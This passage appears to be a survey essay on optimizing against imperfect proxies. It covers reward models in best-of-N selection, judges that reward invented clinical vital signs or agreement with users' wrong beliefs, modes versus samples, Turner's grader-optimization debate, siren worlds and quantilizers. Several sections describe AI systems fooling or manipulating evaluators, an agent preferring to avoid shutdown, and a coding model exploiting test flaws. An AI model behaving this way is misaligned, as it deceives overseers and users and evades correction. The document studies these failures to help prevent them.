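A cheaper approach needs only one reward model. Researchers who study exploration sometimes give an agent a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations that a predictor network handles badly. *From Curiosity to Caution* turns the bonus into a penalty, in four steps:

1. Run typical answers from the language model through a frozen reward model and record the activity in one of its internal layers.
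2. Train a small predictor network to reproduce that activity. This requires questions and the model's own answers, but no human judgements.
3. For each of N new answers, measure the squared error of the predictor. It should be small for answers like those in training and large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and return the answer with the highest result.

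The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the predictor learned only from grade-school math questions in the GSM8K benchmark. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
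| BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the accuracy loss from a larger search, although accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. The best penalty weights were 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 ignores the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it worked best. Accuracy with the combined score fell 7.5 points because the score kept too much of the reward model's error. A heavier penalty would presumably have helped there, but a developer would need to know beforehand how unreliable the reward model was.

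The prediction target also affected accuracy. When the predictor learned to imitate a random network, as is common in curiosity research, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Predictors that fitted the reward model's activity more closely did slightly worse than simpler ones, probably because they could also reproduce that activity for unusual answers.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Typical answers follow the format, so penalising unusual answers favours those that follow it, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

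The paper also proves a result for a simplified model in which answers are normally distributed points in space. The reward model is exactly right along the familiar directions and can be wrong in any way along the others, which do not affect the true reward. Plain best-of-N then obtains a fixed fraction of the best available true reward, however large N is. This fraction is 71% when error and true reward contribute equally to the variance of the score, as in the earlier example with normal errors. With a large enough penalty on the unfamiliar directions, the shortfall stays below a fixed amount while the best available reward grows with N, so the fraction lost tends to zero.

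Both cases always choose the highest-scoring of the N answers, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in the score. Choosing the top answer is tolerable here because the score falls wherever the reward model is likely to be wrong. But the proof assumes that the reward model makes no errors along familiar directions, and the penalty would not account for such errors if they existed.

### Errors that look ordinary

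A reward model can overrate an answer that looks ordinary. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe a visit in which a doctor said that the patient's vital signs looked normal but gave no figures. A model's note on the visit nevertheless recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and exact figures for breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. A language model that judged notes for completeness gave it full marks. Real notes contain the same kind of text, so a detector of unfamiliar answers might well miss it, and a second judge with the same instructions would probably agree with the first.

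Catching such errors takes new information about what is true, and experts can supply only a little of it. Developers often ask experts to label ordinary outputs of the current model, which seldom include a rare error. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labeling outputs that an optimized model would produce. They first optimize a copy of the model against the flawed judge, then sample from the copy, keeping a larger share of its rare outputs. Experts label these samples, and the developer uses the labels to revise the judge. The original model then trains against the revised judge without reducing optimization pressure.

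Envelope sampling gives each output the highest probability it would have under any plausible optimized model, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A model is plausible if it results from optimizing some score within a set distance of the current judge's score.

The theorem limits how far the final model falls short of one optimized directly on the experts' judgements, when both are penalized for moving away from the original model. The shortfall is at most half the optimization pressure β, multiplied by a variance and a coverage factor. The variance measures the remaining disagreement between the revised judge and the experts over the distribution that supplied the labels. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of any output's probability under a relevant optimized model to its probability under that distribution. The envelope minimizes the worst case of this factor.

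In the toy case of rare bad outputs, with β = 10 and an uncorrected judge, the coverage factor is about 957 when the labeled outputs come from the original model and about 23 when they come from the optimized copy, which hardly ever produces the good output. With the envelope, it is at most 2.

In the clinical experiment, a small model wrote notes from transcripts of medical visits. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of the physicians, and a third language model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

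| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but training improved the quality of the notes by only 0.007 over the untrained model, well within the noise.

The other experiment used trivia questions on which a user voiced a wrong belief and the judge rewarded agreement. The model chose the user's answer over the correct one 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but 2.1% after the same number on envelope samples. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope but more than 14,000 from the model.

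Most of the benefit seems to come from labelling optimized outputs, even without reweighting. In the clinical experiment, after 64 updates, labelling the optimized copy's notes without reweighting gave a quality of 0.680, against 0.666 for envelope sampling, a difference within the noise. Reweighting matters more when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts. In a simulation with four such kinds, the optimized copy concentrated on the most overrated one, and labelling its outputs left the other errors in place.

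The theorem also assumes that the experts' judgements lie within a set distance of the judge's, which a developer usually cannot verify. Sampling from the envelope can also take a lot of computation. Some of the simulations would have needed hundreds of thousands of draws for each sample kept. A language model supplied the clinical labels, so any mistake it shared with the judge would have gone uncorrected.

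## Sampling from a learned model versus maximizing a learned score

An AI system can use what it has learned without scoring any options. An image generator trained on photographs of faces, for example, makes a new face by sampling at random from the distribution it learned. In 2022 such generators became the main example in a dispute over whether slightly wrong values lead to terrible outcomes.

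Yudkowsky had supported that claim with examples in which one component of human values is missing, such as an agent that lacks boredom and so might prefer a future that repeats one excellent moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this only shows what happens when a component drops to zero. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks typical, but image models do not make that mistake. Almost none of the generated faces on This Person Does Not Exist look plainly abnormal. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values and leave out boredom. Networks that learn from many examples make smaller errors, and Grace doubts that small errors in values would be catastrophic.

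Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, was unconvinced, and said to wake him when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but thought the most face-like thing they could find would not look much like a human face.

Others answered that nobody uses image generators this way. A generator such as StyleGAN2 turns a list of random numbers, the latent, into an image. Setting every number to zero gives the most likely latent, and one of Soares's critics posted the result, an ordinary face. A defender replied that this was the wrong picture to look at, because someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most likely one, and an agent that optimizes the world would look for the highest-scoring state.

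### Four pictures of a face

The two sides had different pictures in mind, and "the most face-like image" could mean at least three of the four in this table.

| Picture | How to get it | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A sample | Draw a random latent and run the generator | Nearly always an ordinary face |
| The image from the likeliest latent | Set the latent to zero and run the generator | An ordinary face, in StyleGAN2 |
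| The mode, or most probable image | Search all images for the highest probability density | Probably blank, blurry or cartoon-like |
| The maximum of a classifier | Change an image until a classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a face | Often a pattern that people do not recognize |

The most likely latent may not produce the most likely image, because a generator stretches some parts of the latent space and squeezes others. For example, if the latent is a standard normal number z and the "image" is the number e^z, the most likely z is 0, which gives an image of 1, but the most likely image is about 0.37. The ordinary face at the centre of StyleGAN2's latent space is therefore weak evidence about the model's most probable image.

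In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched directly for highly probable images using diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from random static step by step. They ran ordinary sampling down to a chosen noise level, then followed a deterministic path toward the most likely clean image given the noisy one. Following the exact path would take too much computation, so they approximated it, but the resulting images still almost always had a higher likelihood than ordinary samples.

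These images were blank when the path began at a high noise level, looked like cartoon drawings at a moderate level, and were blurry at a low level. The training data contained no cartoons. On face photographs, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, and blurring an image raised its estimated likelihood. In practice, ordinary sampling never returned images with such high likelihoods.

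### Why samples and modes differ

The most probable outcome can be much better or much worse than a typical one. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example of each. "MAP" in the title refers to choosing the most probable output.

In the first, a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with a probability of 10%. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average and has none only about once in 38,000 draws. (The paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the chance that every word is misspelled.) But the correct version of any story is more probable than any particular misspelled version, so the mode has no misspellings.

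In the second, a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 1/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output ε/10, so the bad outputs are the most probable when ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfectly trained model returns a bad output once in a trillion samples, but an exact search for its most probable output returns a bad output every time.

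The model in the second example has no errors, so the failure comes entirely from treating probability as a measure of quality. A bad output that is always the same can be more probable than any single good output, because the probability of good outputs is divided among many versions. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical set, the outputs whose unpredictability per token (a word or piece of a word) is close to the language's average. Samples come from this set and are almost never the single most probable output.

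### Exact search in language models

Machine translation shows the effect in real models. Developers usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations at a time and drops the less probable ones. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, instead found the most probable translation. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one. They applied this to 2,169 English sentences and their German translations.

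| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step (greedy) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. The usual search methods worked well because they failed to find it. The empty translation was also the most probable for 25.8% of sentences with a larger model, and for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens with the model in the table.

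Length explains much of this. If a model gives each token of a correct 30-token translation a probability of 85%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8%. At 80% per token, the probability is 0.12%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.5% would score higher. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) attributes part of the problem to label smoothing, a popular training technique that lowers the probability of each correct token by about five points.

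Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search with the length fixed to that of the human translation. On the subset of sentences where this was feasible, exact search scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Exact maximization did no harm once the search excluded the short outputs that the model scored too highly. The right length is not normally known beforehand, however, and with the usual substitute, dividing the log-probability by the length, exact search scored 36.4.

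Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to models with 7 billion parameters and gave them 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the base LLaMA model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA further trained on full responses to users. This training removed many of the empty responses but introduced other poor ones. Alpaca's most probable response to 46 instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction. When LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, it was mostly an answer to a factual question with one right answer, where the probability is split among few good responses.

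Approximate searches for probable text can also end in repetition. Ari Holtzman and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with beam search on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which concerns models that read text from images, describes how each time a model repeats a token, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. A loop of 100 tokens at 99% each has a total probability of 37%, whereas 100 tokens of ordinary text at an average of 50% have a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

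### Whether newer models still have bad modes

Recent surveys and papers, including *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), still describe empty and repetitive outputs as standard problems. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) notes that greedy decoding nevertheless remains widely used. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which often misses the most likely complete text. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the most probable sequence is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every model.

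Moving partway toward the mode can greatly improve a model's answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to sample answers from the distribution proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for a complete answer x. This is an exponential tilt of the model in which the score is log p(x) and β is α − 1. Their sampler repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects each change based on the model's probabilities. On mathematics, programming and science questions, it nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them.

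Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that samplers of this kind never reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and mostly keep the most probable candidates they find, whatever α is. A simple search that kept the four most likely of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens did about as well as these samplers on mathematics. Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the target distribution much more closely, with α = 4. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems.

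| Model | Ordinary sampling | Approximate sampler | Training to match the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 39.0% | 70.6% | Collapsed into very short answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned to follow instructions | 73.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, tuned to follow instructions | 38.9% | 46.6% | 43.6% |

The base model still favored overly short outputs, and the approximate sampler did well because it never converged on them. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps by teaching the model how long an answer should be.

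Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show when further sharpening helps. If P is the chance that an answer drawn at exponent α is right, then

dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, both weighted by the sharpened distribution. Sharpening helps while right answers are on average more probable than wrong ones. In the limit of large α, only the single most probable answer matters.

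Suppose a model has 100 right answers with a probability of 0.5% each, one wrong answer with a probability of 1%, and 4,900 wrong answers with a probability of 0.01% each. Sharpening raises each probability to the power α and renormalizes. The chance of a right answer is 50% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. It then falls to 86% at α = 4, 28% at α = 8 and 0.15% at α = 16, as the 1% wrong answer gets more and more of the probability. Moderate sharpening is therefore much better than none, even though the model's most likely answer is wrong.

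Xiao and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on 20 mathematics problems and found that the best exponent, α, varied by problem. One problem needed α = 16, while another reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. The best single exponent for all 20 was 2, but average accuracy was 13 points lower than with the best exponent for each problem.

The largest models in these experiments have 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 have. Bad modes became less common with more training on full responses but did not disappear. The argument about rare, uniform errors in the training data applies to models of any size.

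### The maximum of a classifier

A model's probability for an image is a different score from a classifier's confidence that the image shows a face. A classifier only has to tell apart the kinds of pictures in its training data, so its confidence can be far too high on other kinds. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune altered images to raise the confidence of image classifiers. Many of the resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the classifiers labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

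The images produced by raising a classifier's score depend heavily on how the classifier was trained. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT used a classifier trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. Raising its score for a type of object turned a blurry random image into a recognizable picture of that object. They limited how far each image could move from its starting point, so they did not test the unrestricted maximum.

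StyleGAN2's generator trains against a discriminator, which learns to tell real photographs from generated ones and could serve as the classifier. Soares's defenders expected the image with the highest discriminator score to look horrifying, and his critics largely agreed, adding that people avoid this method because it works so badly. The two sides still disagreed about whether future agents would resemble the generator or a search for the highest discriminator score.

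### Adding a scorer to a generator

Many systems combine a generator with a scorer. Guided image generation aims to draw images from a distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(c|x)^w

where p(x) is the generator's probability for image x, and p(c|x) is a classifier's probability that the image matches the request c. At w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and the result is an ordinary image that matches the request. Raising w tilts the distribution further toward the classifier's score.

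Suppose the classifier gives a strange pattern 99.99% and a real face 99%, but the generator is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely to produce the pattern. Argmax picks the pattern because its classifier score is higher. Under guidance, the pattern would become as likely as the face only at a guidance weight of w ≈ 100,000, while users normally choose values below 20. Strong guidance causes other problems long before it reaches such patterns. It makes images match the request better but reduces their variety, and too much makes the colours garish. One participant in the faces dispute described a similar trade-off in diffusion models that generate plans, where putting more weight on the scorer produced higher-scoring but less realistic plans.

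A scorer can also fail on images that the generator produces easily. Schneier on Security's *Using “Master Faces” to Bypass Face-Recognition Authenticating Systems* (2021) describes a search through the latent space of StyleGAN, a face generator, for faces that face-recognition systems would accept as many different people. Fewer than ten such faces could pass as over 40% of the population on three leading systems. Limiting the search to the generator's outputs did not protect the recognition systems.

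Grace's analogy therefore best fits an agent that samples plans from a model of what careful people do and carries them out without ranking them. Such a model can give poor answers at its extremes without doing much harm, because the agent seldom samples from them. But a bad plan is harder to spot than a bad face, and may look good to the people who supply or check the training examples. Rare errors also do more harm in plans than in faces, since a malformed face, like the one made of neon green goo that Grace once saw, does no damage.

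Sampling many plans and choosing the one with the highest score can make rare disasters more common. If the scorer ranks the disastrous plans highest, the highest-scoring of 100 samples will be disastrous almost 100 times as often as a single sample.

Sampling may also be too weak for the most ambitious tasks. One of Soares's defenders predicted that a guided generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces or none, because guidance relies on staying close to the images the generator has learned. A planner that stays close to familiar plans could have the same difficulty with goals nobody has reached before, which would give its developers a reason to give the scorer more weight.

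## Whether an agent would search for what its own evaluations rate highest

An agent can use a scorer without aiming for a high score. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that confusing the two makes AI safety look harder than it is. He started from a common design, in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, rates them. If the designers want diamonds, they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce and train an actor that wants only high grades. Turner calls this grader optimization, and his argument against it has four steps:

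1. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and people cannot build a grader that rates all of them correctly.
3. Some plans therefore get enormous grades for reasons unrelated to diamonds, for example because reading the plan confuses or manipulates the evaluator.
4. A capable actor will find such a plan and prefer it to any honest one.

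Turner compares two schoolchildren, one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard and one who wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. As the first child gets to know his mother better, he spends more time near the gym teacher, because her crush on the teacher affects her judgement. If he became intelligent enough, he would search for whatever odd sequence of symbols and head movements made his model of his mother give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

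The grader can be hypothetical, such as Albert Einstein rating a plan after thinking about it for a while, so the problem does not depend on tampering with a physical device. Turner does not object to grading an agent during training. A developer can reward an agent for touching diamonds without producing an agent that wants the reward.

Turner thinks the design is self-defeating, because the system spends computation both on finding flaws in the grader and on defending it. He was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. Simple goals do not help, since a plan that manipulates the evaluator works as well when the goal is to pick five flowers as when it is to make people happy. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely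 hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

The second step does not hold for every grader. For example, a grader that gives a score of 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to all others cannot be fooled. Turner accepted this and limited his claim to cases where people want a result they could not have specified themselves. He also expects little trouble when the actor has few actions to choose from.

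He argues that choosing at random among the plans with the top grade would not fix the design. Suppose all plans have the same length and offer ten options at each step. If building a second AI to persuade the grader takes ten fewer steps than persuading it directly, the first approach leaves ten more steps free, so ten billion times as many plans follow it. But this count gives every sequence of actions the same probability, which a generator trained on ordinary behaviour would not do.

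### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong had described a similar danger in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines a malicious AI that must honestly carry out any future people approve, but can choose which futures to show them. It designs a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. The AI can hide the suffering because any inspection is much simpler than a whole universe.

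Armstrong then argues that siren worlds don't need an AI to design them. If they are possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find them. The search will also find what he calls marketing worlds, which hide no deliberate evil but look extremely good. Someone who controls a population of puppets can make them show every sign of happiness, so their world will outscore one full of happy people who make no effort to show it.

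Armstrong thinks siren worlds, which score well but are bad, are rare enough that a limited search would usually miss them. A search through 1,000 random worlds would probably find neither a siren world nor a good one, and he guesses that finding a good one might take a trillion. Suppose one world in a trillion is good, and one in 10¹⁸ is a siren world that outscores every good one. Someone who searches ten trillion worlds and keeps the highest-scoring one will almost certainly have seen a good world, and will end up with a siren world about once in 100,000 searches. Someone who searches 10¹⁸ worlds will end up with a siren world about 63% of the time. One of Armstrong's readers suggested taking the first acceptable world instead. In this example, that gives a siren world about once in a million searches, however long the search takes.

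Armstrong also suggests considering only the futures that follow from 25 real yes-or-no decisions. There are about 33 million such futures, and they are much more likely to include a good one than 33 million random worlds. This works only if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is trying to pass the inspection.

Armstrong's inspectors want a good world, not a high rating, but a wide enough search will still find a world that fools them. Turner therefore also needs to explain why an agent that wants diamonds would not run such a search.

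### An agent that wants diamonds

Turner's reason is that an agent can choose what to think about. An agent that understands its own weaknesses can predict that searching for the plan it would find most persuasive will turn up a deceptive plan that produces few diamonds, so it doesn't search. It might rate the deceptive plan extremely highly after reading it, but it rates the decision to search for such plans poorly.

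Turner describes values as learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. For example, someone who likes candy reaches for it when hungry and considers plans that lead to it. The person would still like candy after losing one of these habits, and Turner doubts that anything in the person's brain computes a score that could safely be maximized.

Turner also sketched a program for such an agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing and draws five possible changes from a learned generator. It adopts the first change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, then draws again, and stops when none of the changes raises that number. A critic pointed out that this program contains a grader and a search that raises the grader's output. Turner replied that the difference is in the generator, because training that rewarded diamonds would teach the agent to propose plans about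 diamonds, while training that rewarded a high grade would teach it to propose plans about the grader. He admitted that he had no precise definition separating the two kinds of agent.

The critic is right about the program, because a loop that keeps any change with a higher estimate also keeps changes whose estimates are too high, as Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops did. Turner's agent is protected because it considers few changes and draws them from a distribution shaped by experience, so this part of his case depends on weak selection near a reference distribution.

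Avoiding dangerous searches protects the agent better, but only against errors it can foresee. In Bastani and colleagues' treatment dose example, the fitted line looks accurate, so the analyst has no reason to avoid the highest dose. Turner accepts that his agent can make such mistakes. When a reader imagined the hard-working child learning some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distraction, Turner agreed that this could happen but said the child would not be looking for ways to fool himself.

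Another critic argued that people invent cults and destructive ideologies with only a modest amount of search, even though they don't set out to deceive themselves. The critic worried that an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might invent such ideas as often as a society does. Turner answered that many of these ideas come from people trying to persuade others, but he raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

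### Who decides what counts as an exploit

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner's argument leaves out the designer. A designer who wants diamonds might train an agent that also wants diamonds but understands them differently. Without any internal conflict, the agent may then find a method that it regards as a clever new way to make diamonds and the designer regards as an exploit.

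Another critic gave the example of an agent that runs fleets of diamond factories and finds a process that saves 0.001% of the energy but adds impurities. At that scale the saving is large, so the agent has a strong reason to work out how impure a diamond can be and still count as a diamond. No part of the agent aims to corrupt its idea of a diamond, but the incentive to save energy still pushes it toward borderline cases, where its understanding and the designer's are most likely to differ.

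Turner replied that an agent whose values differ from human values is not looking for the differences, any more than a child who likes mocha is looking for ways to disagree with a parent who likes lattes. He accepts that an agent with values far from human ones would be disastrous, but considers that a separate problem from fooling a grader. After talking with Byrnes, he blamed their disagreement on his own unclear writing and added a definition: an agent is a grader optimizer only if raising the grader's output is its main or only goal. Under this definition, someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer.

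The definition settles what Turner meant, but it does not answer Byrnes's point. The designer now has to teach values that still give good results when a capable agent acts on them, instead of building a grader that no plan can fool. This may well be easier, because the agent would help protect its values instead of attacking them. But the learned values are still a proxy, and they steer planning even if the agent never maximizes them.

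Another of Turner's critics pointed out one advantage of a grader. If the designers do not know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, a grader can give its highest rating to plans that help them decide. An agent with trained values needs the designers to choose beforehand what to reward.

One critic also objects that capable agents may not stay as Turner describes them. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island, where he studies alone and his old habits no longer apply. To keep working, he has to figure out what those habits were for and pursue that goal deliberately. The critic expects a highly capable agent to do the same with all its values and end up maximizing an explicit goal. People do sometimes reason this way, but it is speculation that doing so would lead to a single goal that overrides everything else.

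### Whether harder search wins

Even if designers can build agents that search little, competition may favor agents that search more. One critic argued that an AI that does not approximate argmax will lose to one that does, given equal resources. Turner thought the reverse, because an agent that considers every plan has to waste effort making its evaluations secure against the worst plans it can find. He said he seldom considers more than three plans himself, because he relies mostly on habits and experience.

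He is right about exhaustive search. With ten options at each of 25 steps, there are 10²⁵ possible plans, and an agent that tried to compare them all would lose to one that thought of three good ones. But if two agents propose equally good plans, the one that compares more of them will usually do better as long as its evaluations remain reliable. In the verifier experiment from *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a larger search kept improving quality when the verifier ran the candidates, but made quality collapse when the verifier was a learned estimate. Competition should therefore reward more search up to the point where the evaluator fails. It would reward searching past that point only if customers and developers could not see the failure.

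Another participant argued that planners should use softmax, because argmax selects for noise when estimates of the distant future are uncertain. Softmax does not help much when the estimates are far apart. If an agent rates avoiding shutdown ten points above accepting it, it will still avoid shutdown 99.995% of the time under softmax with β = 1.

### Letting the reliability of the values set the search

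Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes keeping the evaluation but limiting how strongly the agent optimizes it, based on how accurate the agent's learned values are. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, had already proved a very similar result for a simpler measure of accuracy, and her version is the easiest to understand.

Suppose every policy has a true value between 0 and 1, and the learned estimates are off by k on average over ordinary policies. A quantilizer makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, so the average error among the policies it picks is at most k/q. If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q has an average estimate of 1 − q/2, and the average true value is at least

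1 − q/2 − k/q

This guarantee is highest when q = √(2k).

| Average error on ordinary policies (k) | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.08 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.18 | 60% | 0.40 |

Gillen's own version replaces the single estimate of each policy's value with a probability distribution, and measures accuracy by the average probability given to the true value. The agent then chooses the mix of policies with the best worst case, given that accuracy. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-rated policies because their estimates are too noisy.

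This widens the range of learned values that would be good enough, because they only have to be accurate on average over ordinary behaviour, rather than right about every extreme plan. A designer could ask for help with an experiment without specifying everything else people care about, and Gillen hopes to use such agents for alignment research.

The limit depends on a trustworthy estimate of k. Developers can measure the error on examples they kept out of training, but the measurement applies only if the agent's later tasks resemble those examples. Theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites one that put a handwriting classifier's error at no more than about 16%, when it was actually about 1.8%. In the table, a bound nine times too high would turn an error of 0.02 into 0.18 and halve the guarantee. The scale also matters, because if 0 stands for a catastrophe, everyday successes and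 failures may differ by only 0.001. An estimate with an average error of 0.02 is then almost no help in telling which ordinary policies are better.

Gillen concedes that the method limits what an agent can do, which would tempt developers to bypass it. A commenter added that each small increase in optimization would look harmless until one caused harm. Gillen hopes developers will be less inclined to change a limit that comes from theory than one picked by hand. He also notes that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggests penalizing policies that gain unusual amounts of power.

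Gillen would work out the right distribution over complete plans and then draw each action from it, given the actions already chosen, so that increases in probability don't compound over many steps. A commenter doubted that real planners could often break the distribution down this way without approximating, and approximations could cause the increases to compound again.

### What depends on how the agent works

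Turner's argument against grader optimization applies most directly to an agent that searches ahead, rates the predicted outcomes with a learned value network and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Even in such an agent, a second network usually proposes the actions to consider, which keeps the search closer to familiar behaviour. The argument applies little to an agent that produces one plan and carries it out. Developers can make it apply again without retraining the agent if they sample many plans and choose the one a reward model rates highest.

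Whether training produces an agent that searches internally is less clear. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best. Some researchers expect training to favour it because a search with a simple goal is a compact program. The essay argues that training gives a network a fixed amount of computation and puts little pressure on it to be compact, so internal search is less likely than people commonly believe. This argument is theoretical, and the essay acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of programs training favours.

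Byrnes's objection applies whether or not an agent searches for what its own evaluations rate highest, because an agent that acts from habit can just as easily have learned the wrong idea of a diamond.

Measurements on a trained agent could help settle whether it searches for the options its own evaluations rate highest. Researchers could look inside the network for signs that it compares alternatives before it acts, then test those signs by raising its internal rating of one plan and checking whether it switches to that plan. They could also give the agent more time to plan and check whether its actual results get worse while its predicted results improve, which would suggest that its search was finding plans it overrates.

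Separating the goal from its rating would test Turner's distinction more directly. In the video game CoinRun, if the coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that finds it could be learning to reach either the coin or the end, and moving the coin shows which. Researchers could likewise offer an agent a plan and tell it that the plan will raise its own estimate of diamonds but produce none. An agent that wants diamonds should refuse, and a grader optimizer should accept. Refusal would not show that the agent avoids errors it has not been told about, so researchers would also have to hide flawed plans among good ones and measure how often the agent picks them as the number of plans grows.

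## What reinforcement learning does to proxies in current AI systems

An agent that never searches can still behave in extreme ways if its training favoured them. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning to adjust the network in small steps that make high-scoring attempts at tasks more likely. Once deployed, the model acts without seeing the score and may never compare options, so any tendency to favour the proxy comes from its training.

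Training only approximates a maximum. Maier and colleagues give three reasons why a trained model falls short of the best possible score:

- Approximation error: no network of the chosen design can represent the best behaviour exactly.
- Estimation error: developers train on a limited sample of situations, and the network that does best on the sample may not do best in the world.
- Optimization error: training ends before it finds the best network, even for the sample.

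The total shortfall is the sum of these errors. Optimization error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the errors can be, because they measure it by performance in the world. A network that fits its sample less closely can do better in new situations, which is one reason developers stop training early. Stopping short of the maximum can therefore help even when the score is right.

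Estimation error also changes what training optimizes for, so Maier and colleagues treat it as a further flaw in the proxy. For example, a model trained to recognize insects from nature photographs may have learned to look for leaves instead. The other two errors only make training optimize the same target less exactly, and they do not show how far that optimization will go.

### Repeated selection without a search

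Suppose a coding model exploits a flaw in its tests in one of every 1,000 attempts, and otherwise tries to solve the task. The exploit passes 90% of the time, and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. In each round, developers train the model to imitate the attempts that passed. If the two pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of the exploit by nine. Its share of attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, 7.5%, 42% and finally 87% over four rounds.

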